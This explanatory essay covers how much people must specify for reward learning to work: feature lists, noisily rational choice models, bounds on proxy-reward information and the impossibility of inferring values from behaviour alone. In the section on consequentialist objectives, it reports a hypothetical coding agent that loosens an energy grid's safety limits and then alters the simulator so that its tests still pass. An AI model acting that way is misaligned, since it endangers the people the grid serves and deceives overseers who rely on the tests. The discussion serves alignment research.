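# Specification burden in learning from human feedback: features, proxy tasks and task distributions

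## What a designer supplies before feedback arrives

In reward learning, a machine infers what people want from their demonstrations of a task, their choices between two attempts at it, or their corrections while the machine works. It learns a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a score, and then acts to get the highest score it can. Researchers turned to these methods because writing such a rule by hand is hard even for everyday tasks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver weighs following distance against speed, keeps away from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to write down the weights with any confidence. The goal, they noted, is easy to name in English ("personal happiness" would do), but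 it is hard to express as a function of the quantities available to a computer.

Before the first demonstration arrives, the designer has already decided what the reward may depend on, which tasks the system trains on, and how it should interpret a human choice. Specification burden means everything people must supply, by choice, description or data, for a system to learn what they want. It includes these early decisions as well as the feedback, which is the most visible part.

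### Two routes past a laptop

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) opens with a household robot that has to carry a mug of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The user protests, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", but the original instruction, to bring coffee, did not mention the laptop. Roboticists have used similar scenes as a test case for several years.

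The true reward is the function that would score outcomes exactly as the person at the table values them. Nobody has written it down, so the robot optimises a proxy reward, a function that a designer wrote or that the robot learned. The robot uses the proxy reward to work out a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. The reward is computed from features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, such as the distance to the laptop. The feature set is the list of features available to the reward function. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a coffee scene with four relevant features: the gripper's horizontal distance to the laptop, its horizontal distance to the person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup is.

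The usual way to combine features is to weight them and add them up:

R = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Here φ stands for the feature values summed over the whole route, and θ for their weights. The designer supplies φ, and the robot estimates θ from feedback. Abbeel and Ng assumed known features in 2004, and in 2026 Merker and colleagues still "assume access to a candidate feature set".

A short list of features spares the person a great deal of teaching, provided the list is right. Abbeel and Ng proved a bound on how many demonstrations suffice for the machine to perform nearly as well as the expert. The bound grows slightly faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of possible situations. One of their test worlds was a 128-by-128 grid, with more than 16,000 cells, which they described with 64 features.

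For the coffee robot, take just two features. One is the length of the route. The other is exposure, which is 1 if the mug passes over the laptop and 0 if it does not. Route A has length 1.0 and goes straight over the laptop. Route B has length 1.5 and goes round it. Suppose the person's true reward is minus the length, minus twice the exposure, so that θ = (−1, −2). Then:

R(A) = −1.0 − 2 × 1 = −3.0

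R(B) = −1.5 − 2 × 0 = −1.5

Route B is better by 1.5. The weight of 2 on exposure means that this person would accept a detour of up to two units of length to keep coffee away from the computer.

### How a choice becomes evidence

To learn θ, the robot needs an assumption about how preferences turn into behaviour. Nearly all of this work uses the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, in which people choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it with a coefficient β for how reliably the person picks the better option:

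P(choice) = exp(β·R(choice)) / Σ exp(β·R(option)), with the sum running over all the options.

With only two options this becomes:

P(B over A) = exp(β·R(B)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

When β = 1, the model predicts that the person will choose the safe route, B, with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, and will otherwise choose the risky one through inattention or a slip. At β = 0, the two routes are equally likely to be chosen. At β = 2, the probability of choosing B rises to 95%, and it approaches 100% as β increases further.

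The designer also has to choose β. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard practice is to treat β as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. Doubling β has the same effect on the predictions as doubling every weight, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with mild ones.

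The two-option form, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is older than robotics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. The Bradley–Terry model is also the standard basis for the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

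The robot uses the model in reverse, to infer the person's weights from their choices. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: exposure has weight −2, or exposure has weight 0 and only length matters. The chance of the person choosing B is 82% under the first hypothesis and 38% under the second, where B is just the longer route. Each time the person picks B, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis rise by a factor of about 2.2, and after five such choices in a row they are about 48 to 1. The robot can learn this from so few choices only because exposure was already on its list of features.

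Jeon and colleagues showed that demonstrations and corrections can both be interpreted as choices from a set of options. Someone who demonstrates a route has implicitly chosen it from all the routes they could have shown, and someone who pushes the robot's arm has chosen that push from all possible pushes. The robot never observes these sets, so the designer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

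The guess can matter a lot. Listing route A as three nearly identical paths over the laptop lowers the predicted chance of choosing B from 82% to 60%, although nothing about the person has changed. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this effect on online participants who chose routes around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. In a separate group of 37 people, who saw one route on the left and three similar ones on the right, 41% went left, while the noisily rational model predicted 23%. An alternative model that discounts similar routes predicted 47.5%, which the data did not rule out. The group was small, but the noisily rational model underestimated the share going left, as the arithmetic would suggest.

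Corrections can also be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that a person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also drags it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these could be the reason for the correction. In one of their tests, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop, and none of their models learned from corrections to the robot alone that only the laptop mattered. Closeness to the cup was a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts human approval in the training data but is not what people care about. The underlying problem was coverage, the extent to which the training data include the situations that matter in use, because the corrections never showed the two objects apart. Ngui and colleagues then held the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead.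 This time, one model learned something close to the right feature. Its inputs included relations between gripper and object that the researchers had designed by hand, such as the distance from the gripper to the edge of the object's footprint. The models that had to learn such relations marked too wide an area to avoid.

Noisy rationality is still not a good description of people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that random noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fail to act optimally. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the model because human raters keep making mistakes even when one option is far better. They assumed that one answer in ten is a uniformly random guess, which added another number for the designer to choose.

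### Trading one kind of specification for another

The designer's strongest assumptions are in the feature list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that a designer who chooses a class of reward functions assumes it contains what the person wants, and that a designer of household robots cannot know how each customer wants their possessions treated. A reward could use infinitely many features, so any finite list limits the rewards a robot can learn, whether it combines the features with a weighted sum or a neural network, as Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. The 2026 paper with the spilled coffee distinguishes three faults in a feature list: it may lack something relevant, include something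 irrelevant, or describe the right thing at the wrong level, as when the robot avoids laptops but the owner meant all electronics.

A designer can also skip the list of hand-made features and let a network learn from raw observations, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Their system learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from people who compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long. Each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward.

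Bobu and Peng (2022) argue in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that avoiding hand-written features still leaves designers with manual work, because "we now trade hand-crafting features for hand-crafting tasks". A representation is the form into which a system turns its observations before judging or acting on them, and a feature set is one kind. A designer who doesn't write a feature set must get a good representation some other way, and learning one purely from demonstrations takes enormous amounts of data. One shortcut is to train the system on a proxy task, such as predicting the next image, solely for the representation that results. A proxy task differs from a proxy reward because the designer has no use for the predictions themselves. Another shortcut is to train on many related tasks, so that a new one needs few examples. Someone must then choose the task distribution,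 which is the range of tasks, prompts or environments that the system trains on or meets in use, and how often each occurs.

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 100 papers, repeats the claim once for proxy tasks and once for task distributions. In the coffee example, an engineer who never writes down "exposure" may still have to make sure that some training homes contain laptops.

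This argument rests on a close reading of the methods. Nobody has counted the hours on either side, and the word "trade" suggests an even exchange, which the survey does not demonstrate. The survey grants that proxy tasks certainly reduce the end user's labelling effort. The backflip is also a problem for the claim, because where no one could have written the features and weights, comparisons did more than shift an existing job to someone else.

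### What a good representation would have to do

The survey sets four requirements for a representation. It should contain everything relevant to the task, so that it can express the true reward. It should leave out what is irrelevant, because irrelevant content can lead to spurious correlations. People should be able to teach it with as little time and effort as possible, and to inspect and understand it. The first two requirements conflict whenever the designer is unsure what matters, as is usually the case.

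The authors put most of this into one formula, a score ψ for how well the robot's representation φ_R matches the person's representation φ_H:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ·dim(Φ_R)

The score measures how well the best available linear map F translates the robot's representation into the person's. It sums the squared translation errors over every sequence of states s, which the robot perceives as o_R and the person as o_H. Both this sum and a penalty of λ for each dimension the robot's representation uses are subtracted, so a higher score is better. The error term covers the first requirement and the penalty covers the second. The restriction to linear maps covers the third, since a complicated translation might exist but take a vast number of human labels to find. Ease of understanding has no term of its own. The paper predicts that it will follow with almost no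 extra work once the translation is easy, but adds that people may need extra tools to make sense of the translation.

Suppose the person at the table thinks in terms of length and exposure. A robot with the same two features makes no error and scores −2λ. Adding two useless features, such as the number of bends and the distance to an apple, lowers the score to −4λ. A robot that tracks only length has an error of about 0.69 over routes A and B, so it scores about −0.69 − λ. The designer sets λ, and if it is above about 0.69, the robot that ignores the laptop scores higher than the one with both features.

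A bigger obstacle, as the survey acknowledges, is the lack of a practical way to solve the formula. Solving it requires the person's own representation, and if a designer already had that, there would be little left to learn. The survey instead uses the formula as a yardstick for four kinds of representation. The coffee robot could work directly on its stream of camera images and joint angles, or it could use a feature set. It could also use an embedding, a short vector of numbers that a neural network learns jointly and that need not correspond to anything a person would name. The fourth option is a graph, in which nodes such as "mug" and "laptop" are linked by relations such as "on top of". The table splits embeddings by whether people supervise the representation itself.

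| Representation | Does it contain what matters? | Size | Where the human effort goes | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Yes, if the sensors pick it up | Very large | Large and varied task data | No |
| Feature set | Only what someone listed or taught | Small; grows with each feature | Writing, teaching and extending the list | Yes |
| Embedding without human supervision | Uncertain; it may separate the wrong things | Small by design | Choosing proxy tasks | Perhaps, for the designer |
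| Embedding with human supervision | More likely | Small by design | Labels or answers about the representation | Perhaps, for the designer |
| Graph | Only what its nodes and relations cover | Relations can grow with the square of the nodes | Building and maintaining the graph | Yes |

The survey generally concludes that better structure improves alignment and performance but always requires more human effort. Few measurements support this. In one comparison, embeddings with human supervision matched the person's representation up to 60% better than raw observations did. In another, by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, features that people taught one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations, but the advantage disappeared when the teaching was noisy. In a third comparison, supervised embeddings usually did best but did badly when supervision was scarce. No comparison included graphs.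 In the two that the survey reproduces, the researchers specified the "human" representation themselves, with between one and four features. These tests therefore measure how well a method recovers a known answer, and are less informative about how it would perform in a kitchen where nobody knows the right representation.

### Effort removed, reduced or moved

A method described in a paper as saving people work may remove effort, reduce it or move it. Effort is removed when nobody, at any stage, has to supply a piece of information that someone used to supply, and the behaviour scores as well on the true reward as before. The coffee robot would meet this standard if it steered round the laptop although no list, label, training task or instruction had ever concerned laptops. Effort is reduced when the same person supplies less for the same result, for instance five comparisons instead of fifty.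 Effort is moved when someone else supplies the information, or the same person supplies it at another stage. For instance, contractors may supply it instead of an engineer, or the designer may supply it before deployment instead of the owner afterwards. A robot that asks fewer questions but then carries coffee over the laptop has not reduced effort in this sense, because the result is worse.

A single method can do several of these at once. Merker and colleagues start from the finding that people who demonstrate a task attend to some features and neglect others. An earlier remedy was to ask for more demonstrations of the neglected features. Their robot instead detects which features the person neglected and asks comparison questions about those, with a note telling the person what to look at. They describe this as shifting the burden from the human to the robot. In simulation, directing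 the questions beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when questions were few, and in a user study both the directed questions and the notes improved the learned reward. The laptop's owner has less to do, since picking the better of two motions is less work than demonstrating the task again. A language model takes over judging which candidate features are irrelevant. The list of candidates still has to be supplied, and if the laptop is not on it, the robot cannot ask about it.

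## Whether human values can be specified in full, or learned with nothing specified

A designer who worries about omitting something important might try to specify everything people value. One who distrusts such lists might specify nothing and have the machine infer people's preferences from their behavior. Researchers have proved theorems against both approaches, but those against specifying everything are less firm because they depend on quantities that nobody has measured.

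### Why contracts leave gaps

Economists and lawyers know the first problem from contracts. An employer would ideally sign a complete contingent contract, which is enforceable and fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts and argues that both nearly always have gaps. One of its examples is an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The order looks complete, but the parties did not mean that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

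Some gaps in contracts are oversights, because nobody can think of every contingency, but parties leave others deliberately. Drafting a clause may cost more than the clause is worth, or a court may be unable to check whether its condition holds. The parties may also expect to know more later, and so plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design for each of these reasons. A designer may not foresee the laptop, or may foresee it and decide that it does not justify the engineering time. There may be no technique for learning the quantity that matters, or the designer may intend to revise the reward after watching the robot work. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

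Incomplete contracts work because people fill in the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who earns a fixed amount for every box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it, even though the contract does not mention vases. The worker knows without being told that breaking it could mean a bill, a lost job, a bad reputation or shame. Lawyers call such unwritten conditions implied terms. They come from courts, customs and other people's disapproval, and both sides can work out roughly what they are. A robot that gets the same reward per box knocks the vase over, because nothing outside its reward function gives it a reason to go round.

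Adding a clause about vases would not solve the designer's problem. The boxes might hold medical equipment for trauma patients, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that building a community's particular norms into a machine is as impossible as writing the complete contract. They would rather have machines that predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against them. The community would then supply the missing terms, as it already does for people, and the designer would have to supply the ability to read them. They do not say how many terms are missing.

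### How much information a safe proxy reward must carry

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to quantify it. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist, and set aside objectives that score the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate people. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but a system may also score well in harmful ways the designer did not foresee. In one of their scenarios, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who notices this can patch the reward,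 but there are too many such tricks to list in advance.

In the formal model, an outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything the coding agent will ever read and log. The true reward r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer sends the agent a message about r*, which could be code, a set of human comparisons or a list of written principles, and the agent builds its proxy reward r̂ from the message. The agent learns about its environment only after this, so the designer has to write the message without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. Once the agent knows exactly how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, it follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

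The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures, in bits, how much information the proxy reward carries about the true one. A k-bit message can carry at most k bits of information, so I(r*; r̂) is a lower limit on the length of the message used to specify the proxy. If the message consists of a person's answers to a fixed list of two-way comparisons, each answer adds at most one bit.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The first, the "contemporary value", is the best expected true reward available to a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained, random network falls over and stays there, which is useless but does little harm. The second, the "primordial value", is the best expected true reward from maximising an uninformed function, such as a random function of a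 robot's camera images. A superintelligent robot that knew its environment perfectly and maximised such a function would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, and the result would probably look nothing like the world people live in. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where the primordial value is close to zero and far below the contemporary value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold, V†, between the two.

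They proved that an agent can reach the threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ b)

Here p is the attainability, the average chance that a capable agent aiming at one particular outcome could bring it about, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. The baseline b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that uninformed maximisation produces. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far apart two probabilities are:

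D(V† ‖ b) = V† × log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) × log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that these rewards are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can attain.

A toy version of the proof shows where the two factors come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, worth 1, or unsafe, worth 0, that each is safe with a small probability b, and that the outcomes are divided at random into 1/p piles. After the designer has finished, one pile is drawn at random, and the agent picks the outcome in that pile that its proxy reward ranks highest. The designer does not know which pile will be drawn, so the proxy reward needs a good top-ranked outcome in every pile. With no information, the top-ranked outcome is safe with probability b. To raise that probability to V†, the proxy reward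 must carry at least D(V† ‖ b) bits about the pile. The rewards in different piles are independent, so the bits for all the piles add up. Neglecting some piles to do better in others does not reduce the total, because D rises at an increasing rate as the target probability goes up.

This would be like the coffee robot needing a separate safe route for each of a million possible rooms, with nothing learned in one room applying to any other.

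### What the bound amounts to in numbers

Take a threshold of 0.5 and an attainability of one in a million. With a baseline of 0.01:

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits

The proxy reward must then contain at least 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. At one bit per comparison and five seconds per answer, one person could provide that much information in about 3,200 hours, a little over a year and a half of full-time work. Real answers provide less than a bit each, because people make mistakes and questions overlap, but an AI company could still easily afford to collect enough of them.

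With a baseline of 2 to the power −1000, D rises to about 499 bits and the total to about 500 million bits, or 62 megabytes. At the same pace, the answers would take about 350 years of full-time work, which a large company could still pay for.

These baselines correspond to very different views of how fragile human values are. If every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, a baseline of 0.01 means that about one outcome in 2,700 is good. A baseline of 2^−1000 means that about one in 2^1998 is good, as if nearly 2,000 independent conditions, each with even odds, all had to hold.

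Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes to be sure that a safe one is attainable. Using one terabyte per outcome in the formula, with attainability still at one in a million, gives about half a million terabytes. However, the terabyte is the length of a full description of an outcome, while the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in 1,024 is safe, ten bits are enough to pick out a safe one, even if describing it in full would take a terabyte. The half-million-terabyte figure follows only if safe outcomes are so rare that almost every detail has to be right. Marklund and colleagues give no measurement of either that rarity or attainability.

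The assumption of independent rewards matters even more. If the coffee drinker's true reward is a weighted sum of route length and exposure, and each weight is stored as a 32-bit number, then 64 bits determine the score of every route in any number of rooms. The theorem does not cover this case, because the rewards of different routes depend on the same two weights. A correct feature list is one way to provide the regularity that the theorem assumes is absent.

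In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues allow for some generalisation by dividing the outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, so learning the reward of one reveals the reward of the others, but reveals nothing about other groups. The bound keeps its form, but p now stands for the chance of attaining some outcome in a group. It should be easier to attain some outcome in a large group, which would shrink the bound. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would hardly shrink in practice, but they further assume that each policy leads to one definite outcome and that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

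The bound depends mostly on the second of these. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a chance of one in a million independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and with a baseline of 0.01, the bound drops from 2.33 million bits to fewer than four. Similar outcomes probably tend to be attainable together, so the truth should lie somewhere between these cases, but a designer cannot determine where from the theorem.

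### Optimising less, or specifying later

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts by choosing with equal probability among the best policies available without any knowledge. It may then shift probability towards policies with a higher expected proxy reward, but is penalised for moving away from its starting point. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by exp(λ × expected proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the noisily rational formula with β replaced by λ, which measures how hard the agent optimises. If the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, then however few bits the designer can send, there is some proxy reward and some λ above zero with which the agent does better than at its starting point.

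The proof uses a proxy reward made up of a weak copy of the true reward plus random noise. When λ is zero, the proxy has no influence. When λ rises slightly, the noise's effects on the agent cancel out on average, while the weak copy pushes the agent the right way, so the expected true reward goes up. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right λ, and the improvement may be tiny. Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, for example by penalising a language model for moving far from its pretrained version, or by stopping training early.

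Economists had reached a related conclusion about people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite teachers, whose employers can measure test scores but not how well they teach creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can be better than pay based on scores, because strong incentives to raise scores draw effort away from what isn't measured. In both cases the designer supplies less information but accepts a weaker result, so this does not count as reducing the specification burden. Limiting optimisation also requires the designer to choose λ.

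Another option is to specify the reward later, since the theorems apply to a reward that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. In the toy version, a designer who could wait until the draw had picked a pile would need to describe only that pile, which would take 2.33 bits instead of 2.33 million. Marklund and colleagues list three ways an agent could keep learning its objective: from feedback on its observed behavior, from questions it asks the designer, and from the environment itself. They have not proved that any of these avoids catastrophe. All three resemble planned renegotiation of a contract, and the first two move specification work from the time of design to the time of use, so somebody has to be available then to do it.

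### Agreement on many values among many people

The settings discussed so far have one designer with one true reward. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much a group of N members, some human and some AI, must communicate to approximately agree on M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a score from 0 to 1. The members exchange messages until, for every objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi assumes that the members are ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power and that their messages arrive without errors.

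Nayebi's lower bound is a worst-case result. For some objectives and starting beliefs, any way of communicating needs on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. The bound does not establish whether honesty or privacy is among these hard cases.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes a hard case. Every member holds a private whole number from a large range, and the objective is proportional to the sum of all the numbers. The members share the same starting beliefs, so the difficulty comes only from the private numbers. Two members need at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits to agree, which is about 5.6 bits when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

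One person and one machine would therefore need at least 28 bits for five objectives, and about 56,000 bits, or seven kilobytes, for ten thousand. Because the bound grows linearly with the number of objectives, M, it becomes impractical only when M is astronomically large. Nayebi points out that M could be that large if, for instance, people needed a separate objective for every state. Thirty yes-or-no features distinguish about a billion states, so the bound would be about six billion bits.

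The N² dependence looks less secure. The earlier proof counts bits for every pair of members, but a single message can serve many pairs. In this construction, the members could pass a running total down a line and send the final sum back. For 100 members and ε = 0.01, counting by pairs gives about 27,600 bits per objective, while the running total would take about 4,000.

Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of values for AI systems and give up on encoding all of them. One candidate is corrigibility, roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The linear bound is weak support for this advice, since a list a thousand times longer requires only a thousand times as much communication. Another bound supports it better, but covers a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor. For these protocols,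 the communication required also grows in proportion to the number of states and to how far apart the members' beliefs are at the start. Shortening the list reduces the number of states only if the remaining values also make most differences between states irrelevant. A value such as "let people switch you off" may well do so. But such a short list leaves out most of the true reward, so a robot could follow it and still ruin a laptop before anyone switches the robot off.

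### The bits that people have already written

All these bounds count bits regardless of who supplies them, and one reply is that much of the needed information already exists. Before a language model receives any feedback, developers pretrain it on a large body of text, much of it about what people want, resent and forgive. Thirty trillion tokens, or word fragments, at 32 bits each come to about 10¹⁵ bits. That is two million times the larger of the two totals above, though still far less than half a million terabytes. On this view, a designer only has to point to the right values within what the model has learned. The pointer can be short, since picking one out of a million candidates takes 20 bits.

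The lower bounds still hold, because the bits in the pretraining text count toward the total. But pretraining greatly reduces the designer's effort, because millions of writers have already produced that text for their own reasons. It may also be the closest thing machines have to the customs and courts that fill the gaps in a human contract.

How much this helps depends on whether the pretrained model has formed the right concept, and on whether the designer can tell it apart from similar concepts, such as what people say they want or what earns them praise. We can't determine either from a count of bits alone. An older difficulty is that text is a record of what people did, and a record of behaviour, however long, may not be enough to reveal their preferences.

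### Learning from behaviour alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that human values cannot be learned from behaviour with nothing else specified. They describe a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and must infer both the reward function and the planner from it. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour could not help.

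Even then, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and produces that behaviour. A theorem from earlier work on corrupted rewards shows that, whatever policy the machine adopts, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function. The observations have not excluded any reward function, so the machine cannot rule that one out.

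Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, doesn't change which option is best. Other ambiguities disappear when an observer watches someone act optimally in enough different environments. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe may remain, because it comes from not knowing how good the person is at getting what they want.

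In the coffee example, suppose the person always sends the mug by route B, the longer way round the laptop. At least five readings fit:

| Reading of the person | Reward for A | Reward for B | How they choose | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a short route and a dry laptop | −3.0 | −1.5 | Highest reward | Take B |
| Fully rational: wants whatever they do | 0 | 1 | Highest reward | Take B, and copy the person's slips as well |
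| Fully anti-rational: wants the opposite of whatever they do | 0 | −1 | Lowest reward | Take A |
| Indifferent: wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Always B, whatever the rewards | Take either |
| First reading with its signs reversed | 3.0 | 1.5 | Lowest reward | Take A |

Two of these readings would have the robot carry coffee over the laptop to please its owner. Modelling the person's choices as noisy does not settle which reading is right. Reversing the signs of β and both weights does not change any of the noisily rational model's predictions, so a β of −1 with weights of 1 and 2 gives route B the same 82% as before. The robot that learned about exposure from five choices could do so only because its designer had assumed that β was positive.

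### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference is not enough to escape the result here, although it is enough to escape results of this kind in much of machine learning. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

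If a reading of a person fits their behaviour, applying its planner to its reward function produces that behaviour. The program for the reading therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The fully rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings come very close to this minimum, because each needs only the program for the behaviour plus a line or two, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else". Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the correct reading takes just as little extra code, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

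The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct reading takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold for languages that, like ordinary ones, can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers.

They also make a stronger but unproven claim, that any sensible reading of a person is markedly more complex than the three degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. A sensible reading has to include the size of every bias, separately for each person. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as rational,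 and the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. These are good reasons to expect complexity, but even if the claim turned out to be false, the problem of the reversed signs would remain, because the proof of that problem does not depend on it.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that observation alone cannot supply. The coffee robot's designer had already made several. Assuming a noisily rational planner rules out the indifferent one. A positive β rules out the anti-rational readings, and specifying its sign takes a single bit. The short feature list rules out most versions of the reading in which people want whatever they do, since few patterns of behaviour are a weighted sum of length and exposure. People must therefore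 specify something, but the theorem doesn't show that they must specify a lot.

Assumptions this crude lead to errors. If the person goes round the laptop only out of habit, a learner that assumes noisy rationality will mistake the habit for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann regard noisy rationality as too strong an assumption and simplicity as too weak, and hope that an assumption between the two will be enough.

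### Objections to the impossibility result

In daily life, people infer each other's wishes and mostly get them right. Armstrong's later essay, *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, attributes this to assumptions that humans share about one another, which evolution has made very similar in everyone. Its example is a company that wants to filter clickbait, defined roughly as material that people are likely to click on but would not ultimately want to see. The definition depends on a difference between behaviour and preference, so click records alone cannot identify clickbait. Programmers add their own view of what users really want when they choose the first examples, label the doubtful cases, audit the results and decide when to stop, though they may think of this as debugging. Armstrong considers this legitimate and, for now, the only easy method. It can fail where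 the programmers' assumptions differ from the users', and in new situations that those assumptions don't cover.

One objection from readers of the essay was that a machine could assume that human values are simple and that people are fairly good at pursuing them. The inferred values would be wrong, but they would correlate with the real ones, and later work could refine them. Armstrong replied that a preference for simple values leads back towards the conclusion that people want nothing. An accurate account of how good people are at pursuing their values would help, but producing that account is the hard part.

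The other objection was that the reversed reading might not be a real alternative. One chess computer could maximise its score, while a second minimised the negative of the score on hardware that stored positive and negative numbers the other way round. The same wires would carry the same signals in both, so the difference between a rational and an anti-rational machine seems to exist only in the description. The reader suggested that the difference might be physical in living creatures, because misery and pleasure are different states and not just numbers with opposite signs. Armstrong agreed that preferences are an interpretation of a physical system, but maintained that simplicity alone is not enough to determine the interpretation. The two did not settle the matter.

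This second objection has some force, since the theorem concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. An observer who also had evidence about what happens inside a person's brain would still have to decide which brain states count as good for the person. That is another normative assumption, although perhaps one that most people would accept.

### Acting well when the reward is only partly known

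After a designer has made some assumptions and collected some feedback, many reward functions usually remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call all the reward functions that fit the feedback the feasible set. They observe that most existing methods pick one member arbitrarily and treat it as the true reward. They propose choosing the option that minimizes the worst loss across the feasible set. The designer can also use the size of that worst loss to judge whether the feedback is good enough for the job or whether to collect more.

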